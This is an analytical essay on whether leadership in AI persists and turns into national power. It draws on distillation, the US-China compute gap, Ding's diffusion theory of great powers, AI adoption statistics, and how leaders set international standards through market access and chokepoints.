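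In distillation, a follower sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. After training on R1's answers, an existing model from Alibaba scored 72.6 per cent, but a version about a twentieth of its size scored only 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten.

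Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. In November 2026 a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for countermeasures, so it had a reason to emphasise extraction. The newsletter Interconnects attributes Kimi K3's success to Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training, while thezvi thought the model was "somewhat distilled". Both explanations could easily be partly right.

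Stealing a model's weights, or parameters, would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief would get the finished model without paying to train it. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But many people already had that model, and companies guard secret frontier models much more closely. A thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model, and wouldn't necessarily learn how to build the next one.

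All of these methods except original research rely on what someone else has already discovered, so they bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. That cycle would produce roughly the gap that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, which grew and shrank but never closed.

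### The "durable lead" critique

The best-known case against lasting leads in AI is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, published by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in August 2025. Abiri criticised governments for giving up safety rules to win the AI race, a policy that makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri doubted that it would, because AI is software that spreads quickly and the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from nine to two per cent in 13 months.

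Those figures, from Stanford's 2025 *AI Index*, are out of date because they stop at February 2025. The 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, measured six per cent in June 2026, down from nine per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the year before. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around three per cent. These numbers come from different measures, so they don't form a single trend, and none of them shows that the gap has closed.

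Percentages are also a poor guide to how far ahead a model is. Stanford's figures of nine and two per cent were differences in ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. At a rating of about 1,400, a model with a two per cent lead wins around 54 per cent of votes, and one with a nine per cent lead wins around 67 per cent. But the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any model's chance of winning, but it would cut a two per cent lead to about 1.2 per cent.

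Abiri was right that particular advantages are brief. The record gives little reason to think anyone can keep an AI ability from a capable rival for five years. But it contradicts the stronger claim that overall leadership doesn't last, because a leader can stay a few months ahead for as long as it keeps advancing. American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded places at the top since early 2025, according to the Fudan summary, but Epoch AI's broader index had American models in front throughout that year.

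### Computing power

The main reason to expect the gap to widen is that the United States has far more computing power than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

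One of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). China has plenty of electricity to run such sites, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.

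Chinese companies have partly avoided this shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, but a new American licensing rule restricts such rentals. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

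Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot released a model every six months, each two months behind at release, its gap would range from two to eight months and average five. With a year between releases, the gap would range from two to 14 months and average eight. It is optimistic to assume that a company with fewer chips would still be only two months behind at each release.

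Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be a setback compared with late 2026, but China has recovered from a 14-month gap recorded by Epoch AI. Chinese chips are also improving. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, though serving a finished model is easier than training a frontier one. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, but it was less certain about the longer run, which depends on smuggling, overseas rental and how fast China's own chip production grows.

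### AI that speeds up AI research

Computing power could matter even more if AI does much of the research that produces the next AI. A company with a better model would improve its methods faster, which would give it a still better model. The same kind of growing advantage produced a single winner in Arthur's model of adoption, but there it came from customers instead of research.

OpenAI has published some of the most direct evidence. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code to serve models to users.

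If the lag carried over to research work, a follower seven months behind would have agents about as useful as OpenAI's were in March. It would also need the chips to run them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, which is well above a junior researcher's salary. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power can't easily copy that way of working, even with equally good models.

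These figures measure completed tasks, though, and research could speed up by much less. Even if agents did 46 per cent of all the work at OpenAI instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so the same staff would get everything done only about 1.9 times as fast. Experiments also take time to run. That 1.9 limit will rise if agents learn to do more of the remaining work.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluation group METR (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would have predicted a slowdown.

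Loss can fall seven times faster without ability growing seven times faster. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose by about 1.5 points a month from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, then by about 1.6 points a month until November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The models that benefited most from the faster drop in loss may not be public yet, because companies take months to turn a pretrained model into a product.

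So far the acceleration hasn't given OpenAI a runaway lead over its American rivals. In October its GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's best model was only three points behind. Anthropic and Google may have kept up because they also have large amounts of computing power. Followers without it have the most to fear. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that middle powers might never catch up if advanced models both require enormous resources and can rapidly improve themselves.

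### Do algorithms leak faster than chips?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave those trailing in AI some reason for hope when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI ability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than many outsiders had assumed.

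In its data for 2025, Epoch AI speculatively estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Grok 4 still scored lower than GPT-5. Three months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored within five points of it, with about a sixteenth of its training computation.

A lead that comes mostly from better algorithms should be easier to copy than one that comes from hardware. One engineer can explain a training method to another in an afternoon, but a country that wants to make its own advanced chips needs years to build factories and train people to run them. The rapid spread of reasoning models fits this view.

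But inventing algorithms takes chips too. Companies must test many ideas to find the few that work, and some ideas work in small tests but fail at large scale. Epoch AI found that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Some improvements, including the transformer, also save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so a rich company gains more from them than a poor one does, even if the poor one copies them perfectly. Kaplan described computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chips therefore help the leader find new algorithms before the old ones leak.

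How quickly rivals learn the leader's algorithms also depends on what the leader releases. They can learn a lot from a public model by testing it, distilling it and inferring how it was built. A company that used its best model only for its own research would earn less from customers, but it would deny its rivals most of that help. It might build a large lead before anyone outside could measure it.

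## Does power go to the country that invents a technology or the one that uses it most widely?

A lead in AI adds to a country's power only if the country sells the technology to others or uses it to do other things better. Scholars of international relations disagree about which mattered more in past industrial revolutions. The country with the best AI companies has the advantage if selling matters more, but if use matters more, the advantage could go to a country that invented very little.

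### Two theories of technology and power

According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by dominating an important new industry early. Its companies have few rivals at first, so they can charge high prices, and the profits help pay for more research and a stronger military. The advantage fades as other countries learn to make the same products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a summary by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers reached the top through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

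In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, rather than the country that invents it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has many uses, keeps improving and makes other inventions more valuable. Drezner, Wei and colleagues reviewed the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025) for the journal *Asia Policy*, which also printed a reply from Ding.

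The theories imply different policies. Under the leading-sector theory, a government should train a few brilliant researchers and stop their discoveries from leaking abroad. Ding's theory favors training many ordinary engineers, because a technology spreads only as fast as people learn to install and adapt it. Ding calls the schools, courses and professional bodies that train these engineers "skill infrastructure".

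A country that uses a technology can gain more than the country that invented it. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size. Country A invents a technology and builds an industry that adds 3 per cent to its economy. Country B uses the technology to raise output by 10 per cent in industries that make up 60 per cent of its economy, a gain of 6 per cent. If B pays A 1 per cent of its income for the technology, B is still 5 per cent better off. But if A has no competitors, it might charge 4 per cent, leaving B only 2 per cent better off. Ding's theory therefore works best when the inventor has rivals or can't keep the technology secret.

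### Britain in the first industrial revolution

Britain became the leading industrial economy between about 1780 and 1840, ahead of France and the Netherlands. Leading-sector theory attributes much of this rise to cotton. British inventors mechanised spinning in the late eighteenth century, and by the 1830s cotton goods made up about half of the country's exports. If the theory is right, Britain should have pulled ahead soon after the inventions, and most of the gains should have come from cotton and a few other new industries.

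Ding argues that the gains came from the spread of machinery through many industries, which took much longer. The timing supports this. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam supplied only about 35,000 horsepower in Britain in 1800, compared with about two million in 1870. Most estimates of productivity growth across the British economy are also low until well into the nineteenth century.

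France had excellent scientists and an elite engineering school, the École Polytechnique. Ding thinks Britain did better because it had more people who could build and repair machines, many of whom learned applied mechanics at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes.

This case can't settle the dispute, though, because Britain led in both inventing machines and spreading them. A supporter of leading-sector theory can reply that cotton came first and created the demand for everything else. The theories are easier to tell apart when the country that invents a technology isn't the one that uses it most widely.

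### The United States and Germany in the second

Under leading-sector theory, Germany before the First World War looks like the expected winner. Its companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, its universities led the world in chemistry, and it had some of the strongest electrical companies. Yet the United States became the leading economy. Angus Maddison estimates that American income per person passed Britain's in the early twentieth century, and that Germany's was about 70 per cent of the American level in 1913.

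Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. Precise tools made parts interchangeable, so workers could assemble products without filing each piece to fit. These methods spread from guns to sewing machines, then to bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, whose professional societies helped standardise parts and practices. Wei and Solingen note in their review that even in chemistry, where Germany had the better scientists, American companies were good at applying basic processes across many industries.

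Electricity spread too slowly to explain what happened before 1914. In an older factory, one steam engine turned a long shaft connected by belts to every machine. Swapping the engine for a large electric motor changed little. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the main productivity gains came only after factories gave each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and more than half by 1920.

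This case is better evidence for Ding than the British one, but the United States was also ahead in some of the new industries. In 1913 it made nearly twice as much steel as Germany. Whether leading-sector theory fails here therefore depends on which sectors count as leading. America's large home market and cheap natural resources may also explain part of its rise.

### Japan's challenge in the third

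By the late 1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips and dominated consumer electronics. Leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States, and many Americans expected it to. Instead, American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s from about 1.5 per cent a year to well over 2 per cent, while Japan's economy stagnated.

Ding's explanation is that computers spread further through the American economy, especially in services. A retailer that used computers to track its stock could become more productive whether the memory chips were made in America or Japan. American universities had also set up computer science departments early, so companies could hire programmers. The benefits still took decades to appear. Drezner quotes the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

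The political scientist David Kang offers a simpler explanation: Japan had too few people to match the American economy. He adds that Japan put off reforms it needed. Its economy grew by only about 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, and at 3 per cent it would have ended up almost twice as large as it did. China has four times the population of the United States, so its economy could match America's with a quarter of the income per person.

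Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan's income per person was about 85 per cent of America's, and its total output was 71 per cent. China's output is now about 65 per cent of America's, so Ding concluded that China has further to go than Japan did.

Ding's two figures for Japan are inconsistent. With about half of America's population and 85 per cent of its income per person, Japan would have had an economy a little over 40 per cent as large as America's, not 71 per cent. The 71 per cent figure seems to use market exchange rates, which made Japan's economy look bigger when the yen was strong, while the 85 per cent figure seems to adjust for prices. After adjusting for prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, while Japan's never reached half the size of America's. China is much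 further behind America in income per person than Japan was, but Kang is right that China's size makes it a different kind of challenger.

### Criticisms of the diffusion theory

Three industrial revolutions are very few cases from which to draw a law about great powers, especially since wars and politics also differed each time. Ding tried to make up for this with a statistical chapter that covers many more countries and tests whether training in software engineering is associated with wider use of computers. That tests how technology spreads, but it can't show that wider use makes a country a leading power, because countries have become leading powers too rarely for statistics to help much.

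Wei and Solingen worry that Ding's argument is circular, because whenever a technology spreads, it is always possible to find some school or association to credit. They want Ding to specify in advance which institutions work. Ding accepts that the form of training has changed from evening lectures to university degrees, but says its function has stayed the same. This doesn't fully answer them, because a forecaster needs to recognise good training before it has produced results.

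Drezner similarly objects that it may take decades to know which technologies are general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. Drezner also calls the theory "devoid of politics", because it largely leaves out who loses when a technology spreads and how they might resist. Ding partly agrees. The benefits of wide adoption go to many scattered groups, which lobby less effectively than one large industry that wants subsidies.

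None of the reviewers defends leading-sector theory. Ding persuaded Drezner, whose earlier summary of the theory had become a standard one, that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors.

### Why armed forces adopt some inventions and not others

The inventor of a weapon may not benefit most from it either. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that whether an armed force takes up an innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much the organisation has to change, for instance by retraining its officers or giving power to a new branch. He called this adoption-capacity theory.

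An expensive innovation that fits existing organisations favours rich, established powers, but a cheap one that requires a lot of reorganisation can favour newcomers, who have fewer established routines to change. Nuclear weapons are close to the first type and suicide bombing to the second. Some long-established militant groups never adopted suicide bombing, although it cost very little.

Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan had the strongest carrier forces by the Second World War. One reason is that the Royal Air Force controlled the British navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, while the American and Japanese navies ran their own. Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to change military power slowly and through many uses at once.

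Inventing can still matter under adoption-capacity theory. If an innovation is so demanding that few others can adopt it, the first country to master it may keep its advantage for a long time. Developing a frontier AI model is very expensive, but an army that can use someone else's open-weight model avoids most of that cost, so its willingness to reorganise would matter more.

### Who uses AI in 2026

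Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* says that the United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st in adoption. Microsoft measures adoption as the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its second-quarter 2026 figures appear in *Microsoft report* (2026), from China's IT Home, and *UAE leads the world in generative AI use at 73.3%* (2026), from the UAE's Al Bayan. The figure for China comes from an earlier edition of Microsoft's report, described in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

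| Country | Working-age people using AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Singapore | 64.3% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| United States | 33.0% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Japan | 24.7% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| World | 18.8% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| China | 15.4% | 2025 |

The leading adopters are mostly small, rich countries that don't develop frontier models. South Korea ranks 12th (Nam, 2026, *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*) and gained 3.5 percentage points in a single quarter. The American share has also risen from 26.3 per cent, its level in the edition where China's was 15.4 per cent.

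These figures give only limited support to Ding's view, also defended in an interview with The Wire China, that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies, because the estimate for China is weak. Microsoft starts from activity on Windows devices and adjusts for other devices, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that its coverage of parts of China is limited. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. That is over twice the share Microsoft estimates, so it isn't clear which country is ahead.

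Even Microsoft's low figure would mean about 150 million Chinese users, roughly twice as many as in the United States. By contrast, nearly everyone in the Emirates could use AI without making the country a great power, just as high incomes haven't made Switzerland one. Small countries that adopt AI widely can become richer and better governed, which may be all they want. Segal writes that middle powers hope the spread of AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

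Figures for companies vary even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several measures. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI for at least one business function, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 per cent of the American businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. Large companies are more than twice as likely to use AI as firms in general, according to an OECD report cited in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026).

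Ding's theory depends most on how much more a country produces because of AI, which none of these measures captures. Microsoft counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a quarter as a user, just as it counts an engineer who runs a team of agents all day. By the same loose standard, a factory owner who bought one electric motor in 1900 had adopted electricity.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

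Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the transformation will be slower than the technology's progress because people and organisations take longer to change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but companies must still test the drugs on patients, which takes years. Kapoor et al. ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. If only some countries manage this, they could get most of the medical benefit from models that everyone can buy.

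Two of them had taken a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected adoption to take especially long in fields where mistakes can kill people.

The main objection is that AI may be able to help install itself, which no earlier technology could do. An AI agent may be able to rewrite a company's old software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. Wei and Solingen raise the possibility that AI is also different because it replaces workers, which could itself drive its spread. If an agent can do a whole job, the company may not have to reorganise at all, just as it doesn't when it hires an accountant.

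AI has spread unusually fast. Nearly a fifth of the world's working-age population used it within four years of ChatGPT's release, partly because they already owned phones and computers. Growth since then has been steadier. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and by one point in the second. At the second-quarter rate, AI would take almost eight more years to reach half of working-age people.

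How far AI agents can replace the engineers in Ding's theory depends on how well the agents handle open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Installing AI in a hospital is also fairly open-ended, since the staff may disagree about what the system should do, and someone has to take responsibility when it fails. Better agents could shorten the technical work without settling those disputes.

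If agents do become good enough, inventing will matter more again. A country could make up for a shortage of engineers by running more copies of a capable model, so its supply of AI labour would depend on its access to models and computing power. The United States has far more computing power than any other country. A country like the Emirates, where most adults already use AI, would still need American or Chinese suppliers to keep selling to it.

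## How can a technology leader make others follow its rules?

The winner-take-all argument holds only if other countries have no good alternative to the leader's technology. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

### A game with two standards

Suppose companies in a leading country use technical standard X, while those in a follower country use standard Y. Both countries want a common standard so that their products will work together, but each would prefer its own, because the other country would then pay for the switch. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell calls this a mixed-motive coordination game. He recalls that Jack Knight, also a political scientist, used such games to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists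 think.

In this invented example, higher numbers are better:

| | Follower uses X | Follower uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader uses X | Leader 3, follower 2 | Leader 2.5, follower 0.5 |
| Leader uses Y | Leader 0, follower 0 | Leader 2, follower 3 |

The leader should choose X whatever the follower does. If the follower uses X, the leader gets 3 from X and nothing from Y. If the follower uses Y, the leader gets 2.5 from X and 2 from Y. The follower can work this out, so it expects the leader to choose X. It would then get 2 by using X and 0.5 by using Y, so it accepts X without the leader having to threaten it.

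If the follower could instead get 2.2 by going alone, perhaps because some of its neighbours also use Y, it would refuse X. The leader would still keep X, so both standards would survive. Something like this happened with digital television, when the United States, Europe and Japan adopted incompatible standards.

The leader's technology is equally good in both cases. The leader loses control of the standard in the second case only because the follower's outside option has risen above 2, the value of joining the leader.

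The leader could still get the follower to use X by compensating it. The leader gains 0.5 if the follower switches to X, and the follower loses 0.2, so compensation worth between 0.2 and 0.5 would leave both better off. In practice, this might be cheap licences or a say in how the standard develops. Having a good alternative can therefore get a country better terms even if it ends up using the leader's standard.

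The leader's outside option also matters. If going alone with X were worth only 1.5 to the leader, it would rather join the follower on Y, which is worth 2 to it. If the follower's outside option is still 0.5, each side would rather give in than go without a common standard, so whichever commits first gets its way. A follower that had already built its factories for Y could then make the leader adopt Y.

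### Power in global communications

In *Global Communications and National Power*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (1991) used this kind of reasoning to explain how states had dealt with four areas of communications: radio and television broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications (from the telegraph to satellites and cross-border data flows), and remote sensing (observing the Earth from space). Only some of these areas had an international regime, which is a set of principles, rules and procedures that states accept.

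Krasner thought that states in these four areas mostly disagreed about who should gain more. Many other scholars thought that states failed to cooperate mainly because they lacked information or couldn't check whether others were keeping their promises, problems that a well-designed institution could solve. In the example above, better information wouldn't help the follower get Y, because both sides already know all the payoffs. Whether both sides choose X or both choose Y, the outcome is on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

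States agreed easily when they cared only about avoiding a result that was bad for everyone. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, illustrate what can happen without coordination with the $125 million Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 after a contractor failed to convert one set of figures into metric units. According to Krasner, allocating radio frequencies was mostly a coordination problem until the 1970s, because countries mainly wanted to stop their stations from interfering with one another. Then new technologies changed what states wanted and how much power they had, and states began to fight over who got which frequencies. Their relative bargaining power largely decided the results.

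No regime formed for radio broadcasting or remote sensing, because states disagreed about basic principles and some were much more powerful than others. In these areas, Krasner wrote, "Stronger states have simply done what they pleased." A station in West Germany could reach listeners in East Germany without the East German government's approval, and an American satellite could photograph any country it passed over. Governments that wanted a right to refuse had little to bargain with, because the broadcaster or satellite operator didn't need their help.

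These cases support the idea that powerful states tend to get the arrangements they prefer. But in broadcasting and remote sensing, they preferred to have no common rules, so they kept their own freedom to act without deciding how others should behave. This freedom also didn't guarantee a lasting monopoly, as France launched its own commercial imaging satellite in 1986.

*Theory before Policy* (2015), a chapter on the governance of communications, gives reasons to doubt that power explains most outcomes. The United States has often failed to get its way in diplomacy, and how states reach a decision can affect the result.

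### Why Europe often moved first

Mattli and Büthe studied that process in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together set most international product standards. Both are private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Committees of experts, mostly from companies, draft each standard in stages. They reopen questions settled at an earlier stage only if members reject the whole draft, so it helps to take part from the beginning.

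Mattli and Büthe surveyed companies' standards managers, mostly online, between September 2001 and May 2002. They selected companies at random, with larger employers more likely to be chosen, and about 32 per cent responded. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives fuller results, based on 1,385 responses from the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The companies made chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, or iron and steel.

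| Survey answer | American companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
| Think standards should be mainly international | 52% | 93% |
| Usually hear of a new standard at the preliminary stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
| Know of it by the last stage at which they can influence it | Under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body for help | 3.1% | 16.0% |
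| Often ask a government department for help | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The United States has hundreds of standards bodies, which compete with one another and tend to share what they know only with their own members. A European country usually has one main body, which passes on news from the international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, and puts together a national position. This suits ISO and IEC, which accept one member per country and expect it to present a single position. Mattli and Büthe call this fit "institutional complementarity" and regard it as largely accidental.

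Economic power does not seem to have decided standards, because American companies did worse than European ones although their economies were of similar size. The first drafts of new standards differed from existing practice more often for American companies than for European ones. On a scale from 1 (rarely) to 5 (very often), the average answer was 2.42 in the United States and 2.06 in Europe. European companies were also 11.5 percentage points less likely than similar American ones to say that they rarely or never took part in setting standards. A company's size made no difference once Büthe and Mattli allowed for factors such as its exports and the cost of switching to the new standard.

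AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, describes American complaints that European countries vote as a bloc in ISO and IEC, where each country has one vote. Bloc voting may also explain part of the American disadvantage, but countries vote on a standard near the end of the process, and the disadvantage was already present in the first drafts.

The survey is old, leaves out software, and relies on companies' accounts of their own experience. Later research by Büthe and Mattli provides a better test because it compares the same economies in two fields. They found that European interests tend to prevail in product standards and American ones in financial reporting rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*. In finance, American institutions fit the international body better. The relative size of the two economies can't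 explain why each side tends to prevail in a different field.

Moving first helps most when neither side would do well alone. A country that is content with its own standard can ignore the standards committee. The United States, for example, still prints on letter paper, while most of the world uses A4. American economic power has let the country keep its own paper size but hasn't made everyone else adopt it.

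### Wide adoption

The simplest way for a leader to set a standard is to get most people to use it, as happened with Microsoft's Windows and the Blu-ray disc. Each country that joins the leader's standard makes staying out less attractive for the rest, because they have fewer potential partners outside it.

Such standards usually control very little of what users do. A film studio has to follow the Blu-ray format for its discs to play, but it can still choose which films to make. English is the common language of international aviation, which helps British pilots but gives Britain no authority over foreign airports.

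### Patents and votes

A company can also own part of a standard. If a phone has to use a patented method to connect to a network, every manufacturer needs a licence from the patent's owner. Mobile phone companies have fought over such licences for decades.

A patent owner has much more power once a standard requires its method. Suppose a patented method saves manufacturers £1 per phone compared with the next best one. Before the standards committee chooses, the owner can't charge more than £1, because the committee could pick the other method. Once every network uses the patented method, a manufacturer can't leave it out and might pay £10. Many standards bodies try to prevent this by asking members to promise to license their patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

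Decisions by standards bodies can affect even the countries that voted against them. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible, so a private committee's decision can become law in many countries. A technology leader gets no extra votes in these bodies. In ISO, for example, the United States and Denmark have one vote each.

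### Access to a large market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European Union (EU) rules spread to other countries. The EU requires companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there, and many companies then follow the same rules everywhere. Bradford listed five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies don't want to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
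- The regulator wants strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell in places with looser ones too.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. A bank can move some of its trading out of Paris, but a toy company can't take its French customers with it.
- Following the strict rules everywhere costs a company less than making separate versions of its product.

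Suppose an EU rule adds €2 to the cost of each device, and a manufacturer sells 20 million of them outside the EU. Following the rule there too would cost €40 million. If a separate version would cost €50 million in extra design and production, the company will sell the European version everywhere. But if it sells 30 million devices outside the EU, following the rule there would cost €60 million, so it will make two versions.

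Apple has followed one EU rule worldwide and another only in the EU. After the EU required phones to use the USB-C charging port, Apple put the port on new iPhones worldwide in 2023. When the EU made it allow rival app stores in 2024, Apple changed its software in the EU but not in the United States. It is much easier to vary a phone's software by region than to vary its port.

The effect can then spread from companies to governments. Exporters that already follow EU rules may ask their own governments to adopt them, so that they have only one set of rules to follow. Newman and Posner explain in *Putting the EU in Its Place* that the EU can change what other countries get if they fail to reach an agreement with it. A government gains less by refusing to adopt an EU rule if its exporters have to follow that rule anyway.

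They also warn that a big market isn't enough. The United States had a huge market for cosmetics but few regulators with authority over it, so it had little influence on cosmetics rules abroad. The EU's influence on internet privacy owed a lot to the lack of a comparable American regulator. In the dispute over genetically modified food, the EU had a large market and clear aims but still couldn't get its way. On this view, a regulator's influence depends partly on how strong other countries' regulators are.

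### Control of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input or connection that others need and that one state or company can cut off. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that international networks tend to centralise because of network effects and because sending everything through a few hubs is efficient. Businesses build these networks to save money, but governments can later use them for other purposes.

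A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also exclude people from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal control of the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States doesn't control SWIFT alone, so it needs European help to exclude anyone. In 2012, after pressure from the United States, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions.

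Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American cables and companies, so American intelligence agencies could collect a great deal of it. But the US government lacked the laws and agencies it needed to make those companies cut other countries off. It also believed an open internet served American interests.

A network can be harder to leave than a single seller. A country that buys gas from Russia can look for gas elsewhere, but a bank that leaves SWIFT loses its connection to thousands of other banks. Drezner notes in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) that Russia has had uneven results from using its pipelines to pressure its neighbours. Oil is an even weaker chokepoint because there are many sellers and no single point of control.

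The developer of a closed AI model is like a hub in both respects, because it can read customers' requests and refuse to answer them. Its government could use that position against other countries if it had the legal power to give the developer orders. Developers of open-weight models don't have this position.

### Which of these need a technological lead?

| Route | Source of power | Is a technological lead necessary? |
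|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | Number of users | No, but it can help attract the first users |
| Patents | An invention that the standard requires | Yes, in that invention when the owner patented it |
| Votes | Allies, early information and a united position | No |
| Market access | A large market and a capable regulator | No |
| Chokepoint | Control of something others can't easily replace | Only if the chokepoint is an advanced technology |

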